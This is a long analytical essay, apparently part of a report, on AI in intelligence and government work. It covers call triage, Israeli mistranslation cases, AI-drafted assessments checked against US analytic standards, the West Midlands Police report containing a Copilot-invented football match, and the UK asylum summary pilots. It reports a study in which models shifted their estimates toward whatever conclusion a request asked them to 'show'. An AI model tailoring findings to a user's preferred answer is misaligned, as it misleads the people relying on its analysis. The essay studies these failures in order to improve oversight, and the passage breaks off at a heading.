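The check therefore finds nothing about 56% of the time, which a manager might mistake for proof that triage is working. Even if triage had missed 50 important calls and found only 90 of 140, the check would still find nothing about 6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten missed calls, linguists would need to examine about 2,300 discarded calls, more than twice as many as triage sent them.

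The agency can learn more with less effort by repeating the check on ten similar batches and pooling the results, which lowers the chance of finding no missed important calls to about 0.3%. Random checks over a few months are therefore a good way to find out whether the system is missing such calls.

The agency can also focus its checks on the discarded calls that it expects the software to have misjudged. Suppose eight of the ten missed calls are among 1,500 discarded calls in a dialect that the software handles badly. If linguists reviewed a random 500 of those 1,500, they would have only about a 4% chance of missing all eight. It could instead insert old calls that linguists know to be important and check whether triage passes them. This takes little of the linguists' time, but it tests only for the kinds of call that the agency already recognises.

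Whoever checks the discarded calls has to listen to them. A linguist who reads only a summary such as "Caller discusses opening hours and a delivery" will agree that the call was worthless. Keeping the recordings also lets the agency search old calls again once it learns that a group says "watermelon" for a bomb.

Everyday experience will tend to make triage too strict. Linguists will reasonably complain about the 910 calls that don't matter among the 1,000 that reach them, but no one will complain about the ten that matter and were missed. A manager who responds only to complaints will make the filter stricter, which saves time but probably discards more calls that matter.

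### What is known about US practice

*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, was looking at AI as a way to triage much more data and to do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". Since Imbordino works on cybersecurity, the data may be mostly technical records rather than foreign-language calls.

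In earlier remarks, Segal described, besides the sorting method, converting speech to text so that analysts could search for a few keywords instead of listening to thousands of hours of audio. Segal also said that the NSA measured the effectiveness of its pilot projects quantitatively, but gave no results. A useful measurement would include the share of important items that the system discarded, because almost any filter would appear successful if the team measured only how fast its analysts worked.

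In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued for NSA records. Its complaint lists "speaker identification" and "human language processing" among the agency's uses of AI. The ACLU (2024) noted that the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department had found basic gaps in how the agency tracked its AI capabilities. The NSA had since completed studies and plans on AI, but the public had seen none of them. Without such documents, outsiders cannot tell how much foreign-language material the software discards or whether linguists ever check that material.

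### The Israeli cases

The most detailed public accounts of machine translation in security work come from Israel, though most rely on unnamed sources. One police case from 2017 is better confirmed. A Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook, holding a coffee next to a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "hurt them", and Israeli police arrested him. A police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest and his release, according to the Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Translation software has improved a lot since then, but any Arabic speaker could have prevented this arrest by glancing at the post.

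The errors described in the Associated Press investigation are harder to catch. An unnamed Israeli intelligence officer told its reporters that the army used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages. The reporters also reviewed internal Microsoft data that supports the officer's account, showing heavy use of transcription and translation tools after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data did not show which OpenAI models the army used, so the investigation does not establish that Whisper invented anything in an Israeli transcript.

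The army told the Associated Press that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any phone conversation translated from Arabic, and any intelligence used to identify a target. But an intelligence officer described a case in which this check initially failed. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". The machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person verifying it missed the error. The intelligence officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, the officer said, people talking about payments could have ended up on target lists.

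A competent checker could easily miss this. Each meaning is a correct translation of the word in some sentence, so a word-by-word comparison would reveal nothing wrong. The checker had to consider what these speakers were discussing. A rule that only requires reviewers to know Arabic does not ensure that they have the time or background to do that.

The same officer described a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which the system had attached to several people's profiles as the only incriminating evidence against them. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students from one area of Gaza. The officer caught this mistake too, and said that the people could otherwise have been wrongly flagged. The Associated Press did not report a mistranslation here. The system seems to have misclassified the document, which a reviewer could discover by reading it.

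Both stories rest on this one officer's account, and the report mentions no document or second witness that confirms them. In both, the officer caught the error before it caused the harm described. The officer also said that targeting mistakes had been based on incorrect translations from Arabic into Hebrew, but the report does not connect any particular death to a mistranslation. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), the shorter version of the investigation, includes that general statement but neither specific case. The army says that its AI tools have made intelligence more accurate and have often reduced civilian casualties.

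The reviewers' catch rate is unknown because no one has published how many translations they checked or how many errors they missed. These stories do show that a required check can happen and still fail. The Washington Post's account adds some evidence that such errors were not isolated. Two former senior military leaders told the paper that an internal audit had found inaccuracies in some of the army's Arabic-language systems, which failed to interpret key slang. The Post did not report an error rate. Three people also said that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had cut Arabic specialists as it hired more engineers.

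In some cases, commanders may bypass the linguists. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 already used smaller language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew. According to its unnamed intelligence sources, commanders in the West Bank could read this raw material and use it to choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres. The army did not answer specific questions but said professionals led a "rigorous process" to make its intelligence as accurate as possible.

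This may not contradict what the army told the Associated Press. The review rule concerned translated calls and the identification of targets, and the army may not apply it to every arrest. If so, Arabic speakers check translations before an airstrike but not necessarily before an arrest, which can lead to six months or more in prison without charge. Several sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough for such detention. They saw the number of arrests that the tools made possible, rather than the accuracy of the models, as the most pressing problem in the West Bank.

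The investigation also covers a larger model that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted conversations. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, said in a public lecture in 2024 that existing models could process standard Arabic, used in the media and formal writing, but not spoken dialects. Current models are better, but his account helps explain why software that translated a newspaper well might have failed on a phone call.

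Israel now seems to want more linguists. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 from 2021, argued in a book written during a 2019 sabbatical that within five years technology could replace 80% of intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. By July 2025, according to the Jerusalem Post, military intelligence was starting courses in the Houthi and Iraqi dialects, and a senior officer admitted that it had not been good enough at language and culture. Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'* reported that the army planned to enlist more language specialists, citing the head of its intelligence language school. The head of a language school is likely to favour such a plan, but it also fits what the Washington Post's sources said about the earlier cuts.

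### Too few linguists

*The False Hope Of AI For Warzone Language Needs* (Rahimi, 2026), a June analysis from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a US think tank, argues that Britain and the United States should not try to fill their shortage of military linguists with AI. Rahimi blames the shortage on decades of underinvestment and declining language education. AI translation is an unreliable fix, Rahimi argues, because it can be biased, invents content, misses cultural nuances and performs poorly in low-resource languages, which have little text for training models. Rahimi considers human linguists essential for intelligence, fighting alongside allies and other high-stakes operations, and wants both countries to urgently recruit and train more of them.

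The Israeli cases support Rahimi's point about nuance. But training linguists takes time. Some Israeli recruits study for 25 weeks before they begin their service, according to Ynetnews, and an agency that suddenly needs a new dialect needs a stopgap while it trains people. It will also probably never have enough people to listen to everything. Segal said the amount of data the NSA had to sort was rising dramatically while the number of people looking at it stayed roughly constant.

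In the earlier example, if the linguists have time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 calls and choose at random, they will hear about ten of the 100 that matter. With AI triage, they will hear 90. Real linguists would instead start with known phone numbers and names, and might find 40 important calls that way. AI triage would still be an improvement if it found only 50. Rahimi's list of AI's weaknesses is therefore not enough to show that an agency should avoid it, because without the software no linguist would have heard most of the calls that it wrongly discards.

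This defence works only if the agency keeps its linguists. If it halves their number because the software is so productive, they can open only 500 calls, and some of the 90 will go unheard. The defence also assumes that a linguist checks a call before anyone acts on it. A false alarm wastes a few minutes when the machine's translation only helps decide which calls a linguist should hear, but it can put an innocent person in prison when a commander uses the translation to choose whom to arrest. Rahimi's objections are very strong against using AI in place of that linguist, but much weaker against using it to choose what the linguist hears.

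Human review is hardest for languages that almost no one at the agency speaks. AI may provide the only leads in these languages, and a rough gist is often better than nothing. But the agency has no one to label training examples, listen to a sample of the calls the AI discarded, or notice a mistranslation such as "payment" for "grip". It could hire outside speakers, if it can clear them to hear secret recordings, or ask an ally for help. Otherwise it should treat the machine's translation as an unverified lead and look for other evidence.

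## Drafting and checking intelligence assessments

Once a linguist has confirmed that Marcos is arriving with rifles, an analyst has to work out what this means by combining the call with other reports, then write an assessment for readers who will never hear the recording. Generative AI can write a first draft in about a minute, but the draft can draw the wrong conclusion even if every source is sound.

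### The written standards

US agencies judge assessments against ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the standards were part of the reforms that followed the September 11 attacks and the assessments of Iraq's weapons, after several inquiries put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. The standards date from 2007, and the director of national intelligence reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*.

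Under the directive, analysis has to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and informed by all available sources. It also has to meet nine tradecraft standards. An assessment should:

- describe the quality and credibility of its sources
- express and explain its uncertainty
- separate the underlying information from assumptions and judgments
- consider alternative explanations
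- be relevant to its readers and address the implications
- argue clearly and logically
- explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones
- make accurate judgments
- use visual information where it helps

The detailed sourcing rules are in a companion directive, ICD 206. Analysts must describe whatever affects a source's credibility, such as the age of the information, how the source got access to it, a possible motive to mislead, and the chance that an adversary planted it. ODNI also strongly encourages a source summary statement explaining how strong the sources are overall and which ones matter most to the main judgments.

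For uncertainty, analysts have to use one of two sets of terms, and ODNI discourages mixing them.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
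| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts can also state their confidence in a judgment, based on the evidence, the reasoning and their understanding of the topic. Confidence is different from likelihood. An analyst can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 90% estimate that comes from one rumour. To avoid confusing the two, analysts must not state both in the same sentence.

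The directive does not mention AI, but it covers every analytic product, so an AI-drafted assessment has to meet the same standards. The rule on confidence is awkward to apply to such a draft because when a language model writes "we have high confidence", no analyst has formed that view yet. A reviewer who leaves the phrase in is claiming a confidence that may reflect only the model's usual phrasing.

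### Checking one AI-drafted paragraph

The standards describe a good assessment but don't tell a reviewer what to do first. In practice, a reviewer can turn them into five steps: trace each claim to its source, test the stated confidence, look for missing alternatives, coordinate with other analysts, and release. Suppose an AI system with access to an agency's files drafts this paragraph about an invented port:

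> We assess with high confidence that Marcos's group will very likely try to seize the port of Santa Rita by the end of March. Three reports show that the group has moved rifles into a warehouse near the port. It has ended its truce with the dockworkers' union, and it has enough men to hold the port for weeks.

The reviewer starts by opening the three reports. The first is the intercepted call, in which a speaker mentions Marcos and rifles but no port. In the second, an informant describes seeing rifles in the warehouse. The third, from an allied intelligence service, describes the same warehouse on the same day, and a note at the end shows that the ally got the story from the same informant. So only one person has placed rifles near the port.

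The claim about the truce has a source, a newspaper article, but the union leader in the article only calls the truce fragile. The claim about the number of men has no source. It might be a reasonable inference, in which case the assessment should present it as a judgment. Adding a citation to every sentence would not have prevented these problems, since the article about the truce is real and relevant, and the reviewer had to read it to see the problem.

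In May 2024 the CIA's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, told the Associated Press that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from" (republished in Fortune, 2024). A ten-page assessment might contain 80 factual claims, which would take four hours to trace to their sources at three minutes each. Analysts who write their own drafts have already read most of the sources, whereas the reviewer of an AI draft may be opening them for the first time.

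The next step is to test the confidence. The first sentence breaks the rule against combining confidence with likelihood, which is easy to fix. It is harder to decide whether "very likely" is right. Suppose analysts would have put the chance of a seizure at 25% before seeing any of these reports, which is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose also that an independent report of rifles near the port is three times as probable if the group is planning a seizure as it is otherwise. Each such report then multiplies the odds by three:

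- one report: odds of 1 to 1, or 50%
- two reports: odds of 3 to 1, or 75%
- three reports: odds of 9 to 1, or 90%

The draft says "very likely" because it counts three reports, but they all come from one source, which supports only "roughly even chance". Analysts seldom have such exact numbers, but counting one source several times is a serious error however they reason, and someone reading only the draft could not detect it.

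The reviewer looks for missing alternatives by asking why else a group might keep rifles near a port. It might plan to ship them abroad, sell them locally or defend itself against a rival. The draft's judgment depends on an unstated assumption that the group would use the rifles against the port. ODNI wants analysts to state such an assumption when an argument depends on it, and to name indicators that would change the judgment. For example, a cargo booking would suggest a plan to ship the rifles, and bribes to the port's guards would suggest a plan to seize the port.

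The reviewer then sends the paragraph to other analysts. A specialist on the unions replies that the two sides renewed the truce last week. An analyst at another agency thinks a shipment is more likely than a seizure. Under the directive, readers should learn about such differences when they are significant. Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence if they have all used the same AI system on the same files, because they may all be repeating the same mistake.

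A manager can then release a corrected version:

> There is a roughly even chance that Marcos's group will try to seize the port of Santa Rita by the end of March. An informant saw rifles in a warehouse near the port, and an allied service passed on the same account. In an intercepted call, a speaker said that Marcos was bringing rifles but did not say where. The group may instead plan to ship them abroad, as analysts at another agency believe, and a cargo booking would support that view. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on one informant.

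This version is longer and less exciting, but a port official could make a better decision with it. A reviewer can also be too cautious. If the reviewer had simply changed "very likely" to "possible", nobody could have proved the assessment wrong, but ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to avoid being wrong.

The directive also provides for checks after release. Each agency must evaluate its products against the standards, and ODNI runs a wider review and reports its findings to Congress. These evaluations could show whether AI drafts are worse than human ones, provided the agencies record which products AI drafted.

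It is unclear how much a good evaluation would prove. The academic paper *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. The first matters particularly for software that scores drafts. If two experienced reviewers would disagree about whether a paragraph considers enough alternatives, the software's score depends on which reviewer it imitates.

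### What US agencies have disclosed

The CIA plans to use AI for both drafting and checking. In the speech of April 9, 2026, Michael Ellis said that AI "co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years. Defense One reported that they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. Politico's story, reproduced in Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), adds that they would help test conclusions. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

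Ellis also said that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". But key judgments are the main conclusions of an assessment, so an AI that drafts them is at least suggesting what analysts should conclude. Analysts may reject these suggestions, and how often they do would be a good measure of whether they or the software are doing the thinking.

Comparing drafts with the standards looks like a safer use. Software can reliably detect a sentence that combines confidence with likelihood, or a claim without a citation. With access to the files, it might also detect that two reports share an informant. It could not detect that the union had renewed its truce if nobody had filed a report. If one model both writes and checks the draft, it may repeat its mistake in the check. A clean result should therefore not replace the reviewer's tracing.

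The disclosure of the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report attracted the most attention. Defense One, Politico and Semafor differed on whether people were involved, but none quotes Ellis directly about the report, so the differences could come from the journalists.

The coverage doesn't identify the report's subject, sources, readers or AI system, or establish whether an officer chose the question, checked the text or approved its release. Politico called the report "autonomous", which could mean that nobody edited the draft or that nobody saw it before it went out. Those two possibilities carry very different levels of risk.

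The report may not have been an assessment. In Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a technologist who attended the speech called the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the CIA that runs human sources and mostly produces raw reporting. If this detail is right, the AI may have written up information from a source, which requires much less judgment than a forecast about a port. But the detail comes from one enthusiastic blog post, and no other account confirms it.

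CIA Director John Ratcliffe's remarks in June were more about speed than review. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he promised to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". Buying a new piece of technology for the whole agency used to take up to 24 months on average, plus at least nine for a security assessment. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Ratcliffe also said that "only people can decide which path to follow".

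Taking risks and correcting course makes sense when mistakes show up quickly. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, customers complain. But an assessment that wrongly calls a seizure "very likely" may never draw a complaint, because the port adds guards, no attack happens, and everyone can credit the warning. The CIA would therefore need to look for errors by tracing a sample of AI-drafted assessments back to their sources. Insurance Journal (2026), reporting on the speech, noted that guidelines on AI tools had not directly specified how much human involvement they would require.

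The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, puts a standard template around its AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. In remarks reported by Breaking Defense, he said that "no human hands" are involved in the template or in sending the product out. He suggested that the NGA was the first US intelligence agency to use such a label routinely. ExecutiveGov also reported the label and Whitworth's view that the president, the defence secretary and military commanders need to understand it.

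A "machine-generated" label is useful because it doesn't imply that a person checked the product. A commander who sees it can ask for a human analyst's opinion before acting. The label doesn't show how often the software is wrong, though, and it works best when AI did all the work. Most CIA assessments will probably combine AI and human work. If an analyst rewrites half of an AI draft, the label is misleading, but so is leaving it off. A better note would record what the AI drafted and which sources a person opened.

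### When AI shapes the question

A reviewer who follows the five steps starts with a draft, but Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that AI influences the analysis before a draft exists. Earlier advances, such as new sensors and faster computers, gave analysts more material, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI also suggests explanations and ways to break down a problem, and can do so at every stage. It therefore affects which question an analyst asks and which answers seem worth considering.

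In the port example, an analyst might begin by asking an AI system what Marcos's group could be planning. The system suggests a seizure, a blockade or an attack on the union. The analyst chooses seizure, investigates it carefully and writes the whole assessment without further help. A reviewer can confirm every claim and still not think of a shipment, because the analyst never raised it. A label saying that a human wrote the text would be true, but it would omit the AI's most important contribution, which was the list of possibilities the analyst chose from.

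Pfaff also expects AI to draw analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and thinks that busy analysts may accept its text uncritically. She makes five recommendations:

- Mark what the AI contributed, and describe the prompts that produced it.
- Reinforce human methods such as dissent, devil's advocacy and structured analysis of alternatives.
- Use several AI models alongside human judgment, so that analysts don't all converge on one answer.
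- Train analysts to understand AI's weaknesses and evaluate its output critically.
- Keep audit logs, validate results, and investigate cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

The first recommendation would help the reviewer in the port example, who could read the opening exchange and see that the AI offered only three hostile plans. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* similarly proposes using AI tools to keep a searchable log of the alternatives and biases an analyst considered, which finished documents usually omit. But a day's conversation with an AI system can easily be longer than the assessment, so reviewers would probably read the log only for the most important products.

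Part of Pfaff's second recommendation takes only about five minutes. Before opening the AI system, an analyst can write down every explanation that comes to mind. If the analyst's list includes a shipment and the AI's doesn't, the analyst will notice. If the AI suggests something the analyst missed, it has improved the work. Pfaff offers an argument rather than an experiment, so the strength of the effect isn't shown, but the precaution seems worthwhile even if the effect is small.

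In *AI and Expertise*, published in September 2026 in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin takes a more favourable view of handing work to AI. Martin argues that intelligence is already a form of delegation. Policymakers cannot attend another country's private meetings or watch its missiles, so they delegate collecting and interpreting the information to an intelligence service. On this view, relying on conclusions one didn't reach oneself is not new, and the practical problem is deciding what to delegate and on what terms.

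This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an analyst must do all the reasoning personally, but it doesn't fully answer Pfaff, because delegation works best when people know they have delegated something. A policymaker knows the assessment came from the CIA and can ask the analyst what else the agency considered. The analyst who asked for a list of possible plans may think of it as a quick search and not realise that the AI has narrowed the question. To delegate deliberately, the analyst would decide in advance which tasks to give the AI. For instance, the AI might collect every mention of the warehouse while the analyst proposes the explanations.

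Some proposals would leave even less room for a final check. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an earlier article in the same CIA journal, describes a model in which collection, analysis and dissemination happen at the same time and adapt to one another. Readers would get new information much sooner, but a continuously changing assessment has no finished draft to trace before release. An agency that adopted this model would have to specify which changes need a person's approval, such as any change from "likely" to "very likely".

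### Testing the request as well as the draft

The wording of a request can influence the answer even when the analyst has already settled on a question. Allen and Peterson tested this in *Intelligence Without Integrity* (February 2026) with fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They knew the right answer because they had invented the data, which covered prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. The mergers raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. Because the increases phased in gradually, a competent but simple analysis would give an average rise of about 2%, while the true average at the end of the period was about 4%.

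Each model got the same data with one of three requests. The neutral one began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two asked the model to "show" that hospitals raised prices, or that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran each request 30 times per model, or 15 times for Google's models because of the cost, and then repeated the experiment with the data relabelled as shop revenue, for a total of 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions and was not given the model or request behind each response. A research assistant who checked 46 responses closely agreed with the results.

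When the request was to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller effects than they did for the neutral request. Asking for a rise tended to have the opposite effect. Allen and Peterson measured how far the estimates moved towards the "no rise" answer as follows:

shift = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) ÷ neutral estimate

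If a model estimates 2% for the neutral request and 0.5% under pressure, the shift is 0.75. The models that were most accurate on the neutral request generally shifted the most. Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model can use a wider range of defensible ways to analyse the data and is better at inferring what the user wants. An agency that chose its AI system by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that is more easily influenced by its users.

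The result calls for caution because "I want to show" could reasonably sound like a request for the best case for one side, and the study had no human analysts for comparison. Some of the apparent trade-off may also come from the measure, because a weak model with erratic estimates has no stable neutral answer to move away from. Allen and Peterson don't claim that the pattern will hold for tasks that rely on unstructured judgment, as much intelligence work does, and developers have since released newer models. Still, the new wording gave the models no new information about the hospitals, so it should not have changed their estimates.

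This matters for intelligence because the directive forbids letting a preferred policy influence a judgment. An analyst who thinks the port needs more guards might type "show that Marcos's group is preparing to seize the port" without meaning to bias the assessment. The AI's paragraph can still cite real reports and use the right terms for probability. A reviewer who sees only that paragraph can judge whether the evidence supports it, but can't tell whether the AI would have written the opposite if asked differently.

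Repeated runs can reveal the effect of a leading request, but the reviewer also has to vary the wording. Suppose the AI concludes that a seizure is "likely" or "very likely" in 95% of its responses to the leading request, but in only 50% of its responses to "what is Marcos's group planning?" Five runs of the leading request would all reach that conclusion about 77% of the time, which looks reassuring. Five runs of the neutral request would all reach it only about 3% of the time.

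Allen and Peterson recommend comparing neutral, confirming and disconfirming versions of a question. A reviewer could run each version ten times and record only the probability term in each response, which should take much less time than tracing a long assessment. If the results are similar across all three, the wording probably isn't determining the conclusion. If they differ, the reviewer should set the drafts aside and work from the sources.

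All thirty runs can agree and still be wrong, since they draw on the same files and might all count the informant's story twice. A high-stakes assessment therefore needs both repeated runs, to test whether the conclusion depends on the request, and tracing, to test whether it follows from the evidence.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, a British force, produced the best-documented public example of an AI error in an official intelligence product. Before a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025, the force recommended to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, that visiting fans not attend. A police report to the group stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023. The two clubs played no such match.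 The US standards don't apply to British police, and exclude purely law enforcement information even in the United States, but the same steps help show what went wrong.

The timing is important. The chief inspector of constabulary reviewed recordings, documents and interviews for the government, and Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, sets out the following sequence:

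- October 1: an officer speaks to Dutch police about disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024. Nobody records the meeting, and the officer turns his handwritten notes into an email and disposes of them.
- October 7: the silver commander, who plans the police operation, briefs the group. Cooke found this briefing materially accurate.
- October 10: the gold commander, who sets the strategy, sends the group's chair a letter with several inaccurate claims about Amsterdam.
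- October 16: other officers brief the group without repeating those claims, and the group advises giving Maccabi fans no tickets.
- October 24: after public criticism of that advice, the group meets again. It receives a longer written report, which includes the invented match.

The invented match did not cause the original decision, because the police had not yet presented it to the group. It appeared in the report the police wrote to justify their position when the group reconsidered. The group's chair had said the group would rely on this report for a "wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The group kept the ban, but it might have done so without the false sentence, because the report also covered the risk of protests and other disorder.

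An interviewee from the force told Cooke that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and described it as an AI hallucination. It was then missed by whoever passed on the search result, the silver commander who prepared the report, the senior leaders who approved it and the group that received it. Each had a chance to review it, but approval of a report doesn't mean that anyone has traced its claims to a source. Looking up the fixture would have revealed the problem within minutes.

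The force also bypassed a check that might have worked. Some of the report's material did not go through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the force had asked the UK Football Policing Unit for an outside review of its intelligence and decisions, and that review is dated October 21. The written report is dated October 23, so the reviewers probably never saw the invented match.

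The match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed in the report, and ordinary human error could explain several of the others. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. In fact, a Maccabi fan had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had dealt with the disorder. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a different match, in Paris.

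Copilot may have introduced errors other than the match. The parliamentary committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query, and found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". Readers of the official accounts therefore can't clearly separate the AI errors from the human ones.

Both Cooke and the committee concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's view of Maccabi fans. Cooke found that this influenced the content and strength of what the police told the group. It would also help explain why the false sentence went uncorrected, since an officer who already believed these fans were unusually dangerous would have had little reason to question a claim about a previous match in Britain that seemed to fit that belief. To find out whether the force's expectations also influenced the AI's output, an investigator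 would need the exact Copilot query and the results of a neutrally worded version.

Chief Constable Craig Guildford twice denied that the force had used AI for the report, first to Cooke's inspectors and then to MPs on January 6, 2026. He told MPs that the error came from a Google search, then admitted in a letter on January 14 that it came from Copilot, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Marking the sentence "Copilot, not checked" would have prevented the wrong answer, and would probably have prompted someone to check the match before the report went out.

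The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026) reported that the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that day that she had lost confidence in Guildford. In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, by then the former chief constable, along with three officers and a staff member. The IOPC said its investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence, but the announcement was not a finding of misconduct against any of the five.

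## Summarising case files and evidence in civilian agencies

Several people approved the West Midlands police report without looking up the invented match. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, was more careful when it tested AI summaries of asylum interviews in 2024. Specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and they rejected 9%. Few agencies have published how often human checks stopped AI outputs, so this figure is valuable, although it is weak evidence of how well ordinary caseworkers would have done.

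### The asylum pilots

A caseworker decides an asylum claim from the transcript of the claimant's interview, any other evidence, and official information about the claimant's country. The transcript alone can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools meant to speed this up. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chatbot that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in each country. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), an investigation by the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the department to suspend both tools.

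In a hypothetical asylum case, a woman tells her interviewer that police detained her twice, once over a traffic offence and once for attending a banned church. The summary of the interview mentions only the traffic detention, so it is accurate but omits the reason she is claiming asylum.

The department compared caseworkers who had a tool with caseworkers who did not:

| | Summary tool | Search tool |
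| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Logged cases with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Logged cases without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Each tool went to two offices, which the department picked because they were available. Caseworkers logged their own cases, and some answered a survey or gave an interview afterwards. Assessors scored a sample of the decisions in Calibre, the department's usual quality system.

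The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision. The government then promised savings of "up to an hour per case" in a press release, as reported in *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* by EIN, an immigration law news service. That figure is presumably the 23 minutes plus the search tool's 37. But the two pilots took place in different offices, so they did not measure how much time a caseworker would save by using both tools.

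Assessors upheld a similar share of decisions with and without each tool, and linked none of the failures to the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if assessors had scored all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot, a difference of several percentage points could easily have been due to chance.

### What the 9% leaves open

Technical specialists, who also assess the quality of caseworkers' decisions, checked the summaries. When they found a summary inaccurate or incomplete, they removed it, and the caseworker handled the claim in the usual way. If the pilot produced roughly one summary for each logged case, the specialists removed about 30.

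The check changed what some caseworkers read. Nobody knows whether it changed any decision, because a caseworker given the faulty summary might have noticed the problem in the transcript. The department didn't test whether caseworkers would notice. Testing this on live claims would have been wrong, but the department could have given caseworkers the rejected summaries alongside closed cases and counted how many they caught.

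The pilot's other good results were also based on summaries that a specialist had already approved. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, and assessors saw no fall in quality, but the pilot did not test whether these results would hold without specialist review.

The 9% also does not show how many faulty summaries the specialists missed. The evaluation reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries that remained. That is six of the 26 people who answered the survey in the first phase, as the evaluation excluded the six replies from the second. They may have seen errors or simply been cautious. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each fact came from, and some caseworkers said this nearly cancelled the time saving.

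The specialists may not have caught everything. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the government's independent borders inspector, found that senior caseworkers who rechecked specialists' assessments of asylum decisions rated only 38% of the assessments satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Scoring a decision is harder than checking a summary against a transcript, so the specialists probably did better on summaries.

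The time saving may not include the specialists' work either. The 23-minute figure comes from comparing caseworkers' times, and the evaluation doesn't report how long specialists took. The 9% of summaries that specialists rejected saved no time, so the average saving across all summaries was about 21 minutes. If a specialist took longer than that to check one, the department lost staff time overall. A proper check means reading the transcript, which took caseworkers without the tool over an hour, so checking every summary this carefully would have been hard to justify on efficiency grounds alone.

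### From every summary to a small sample

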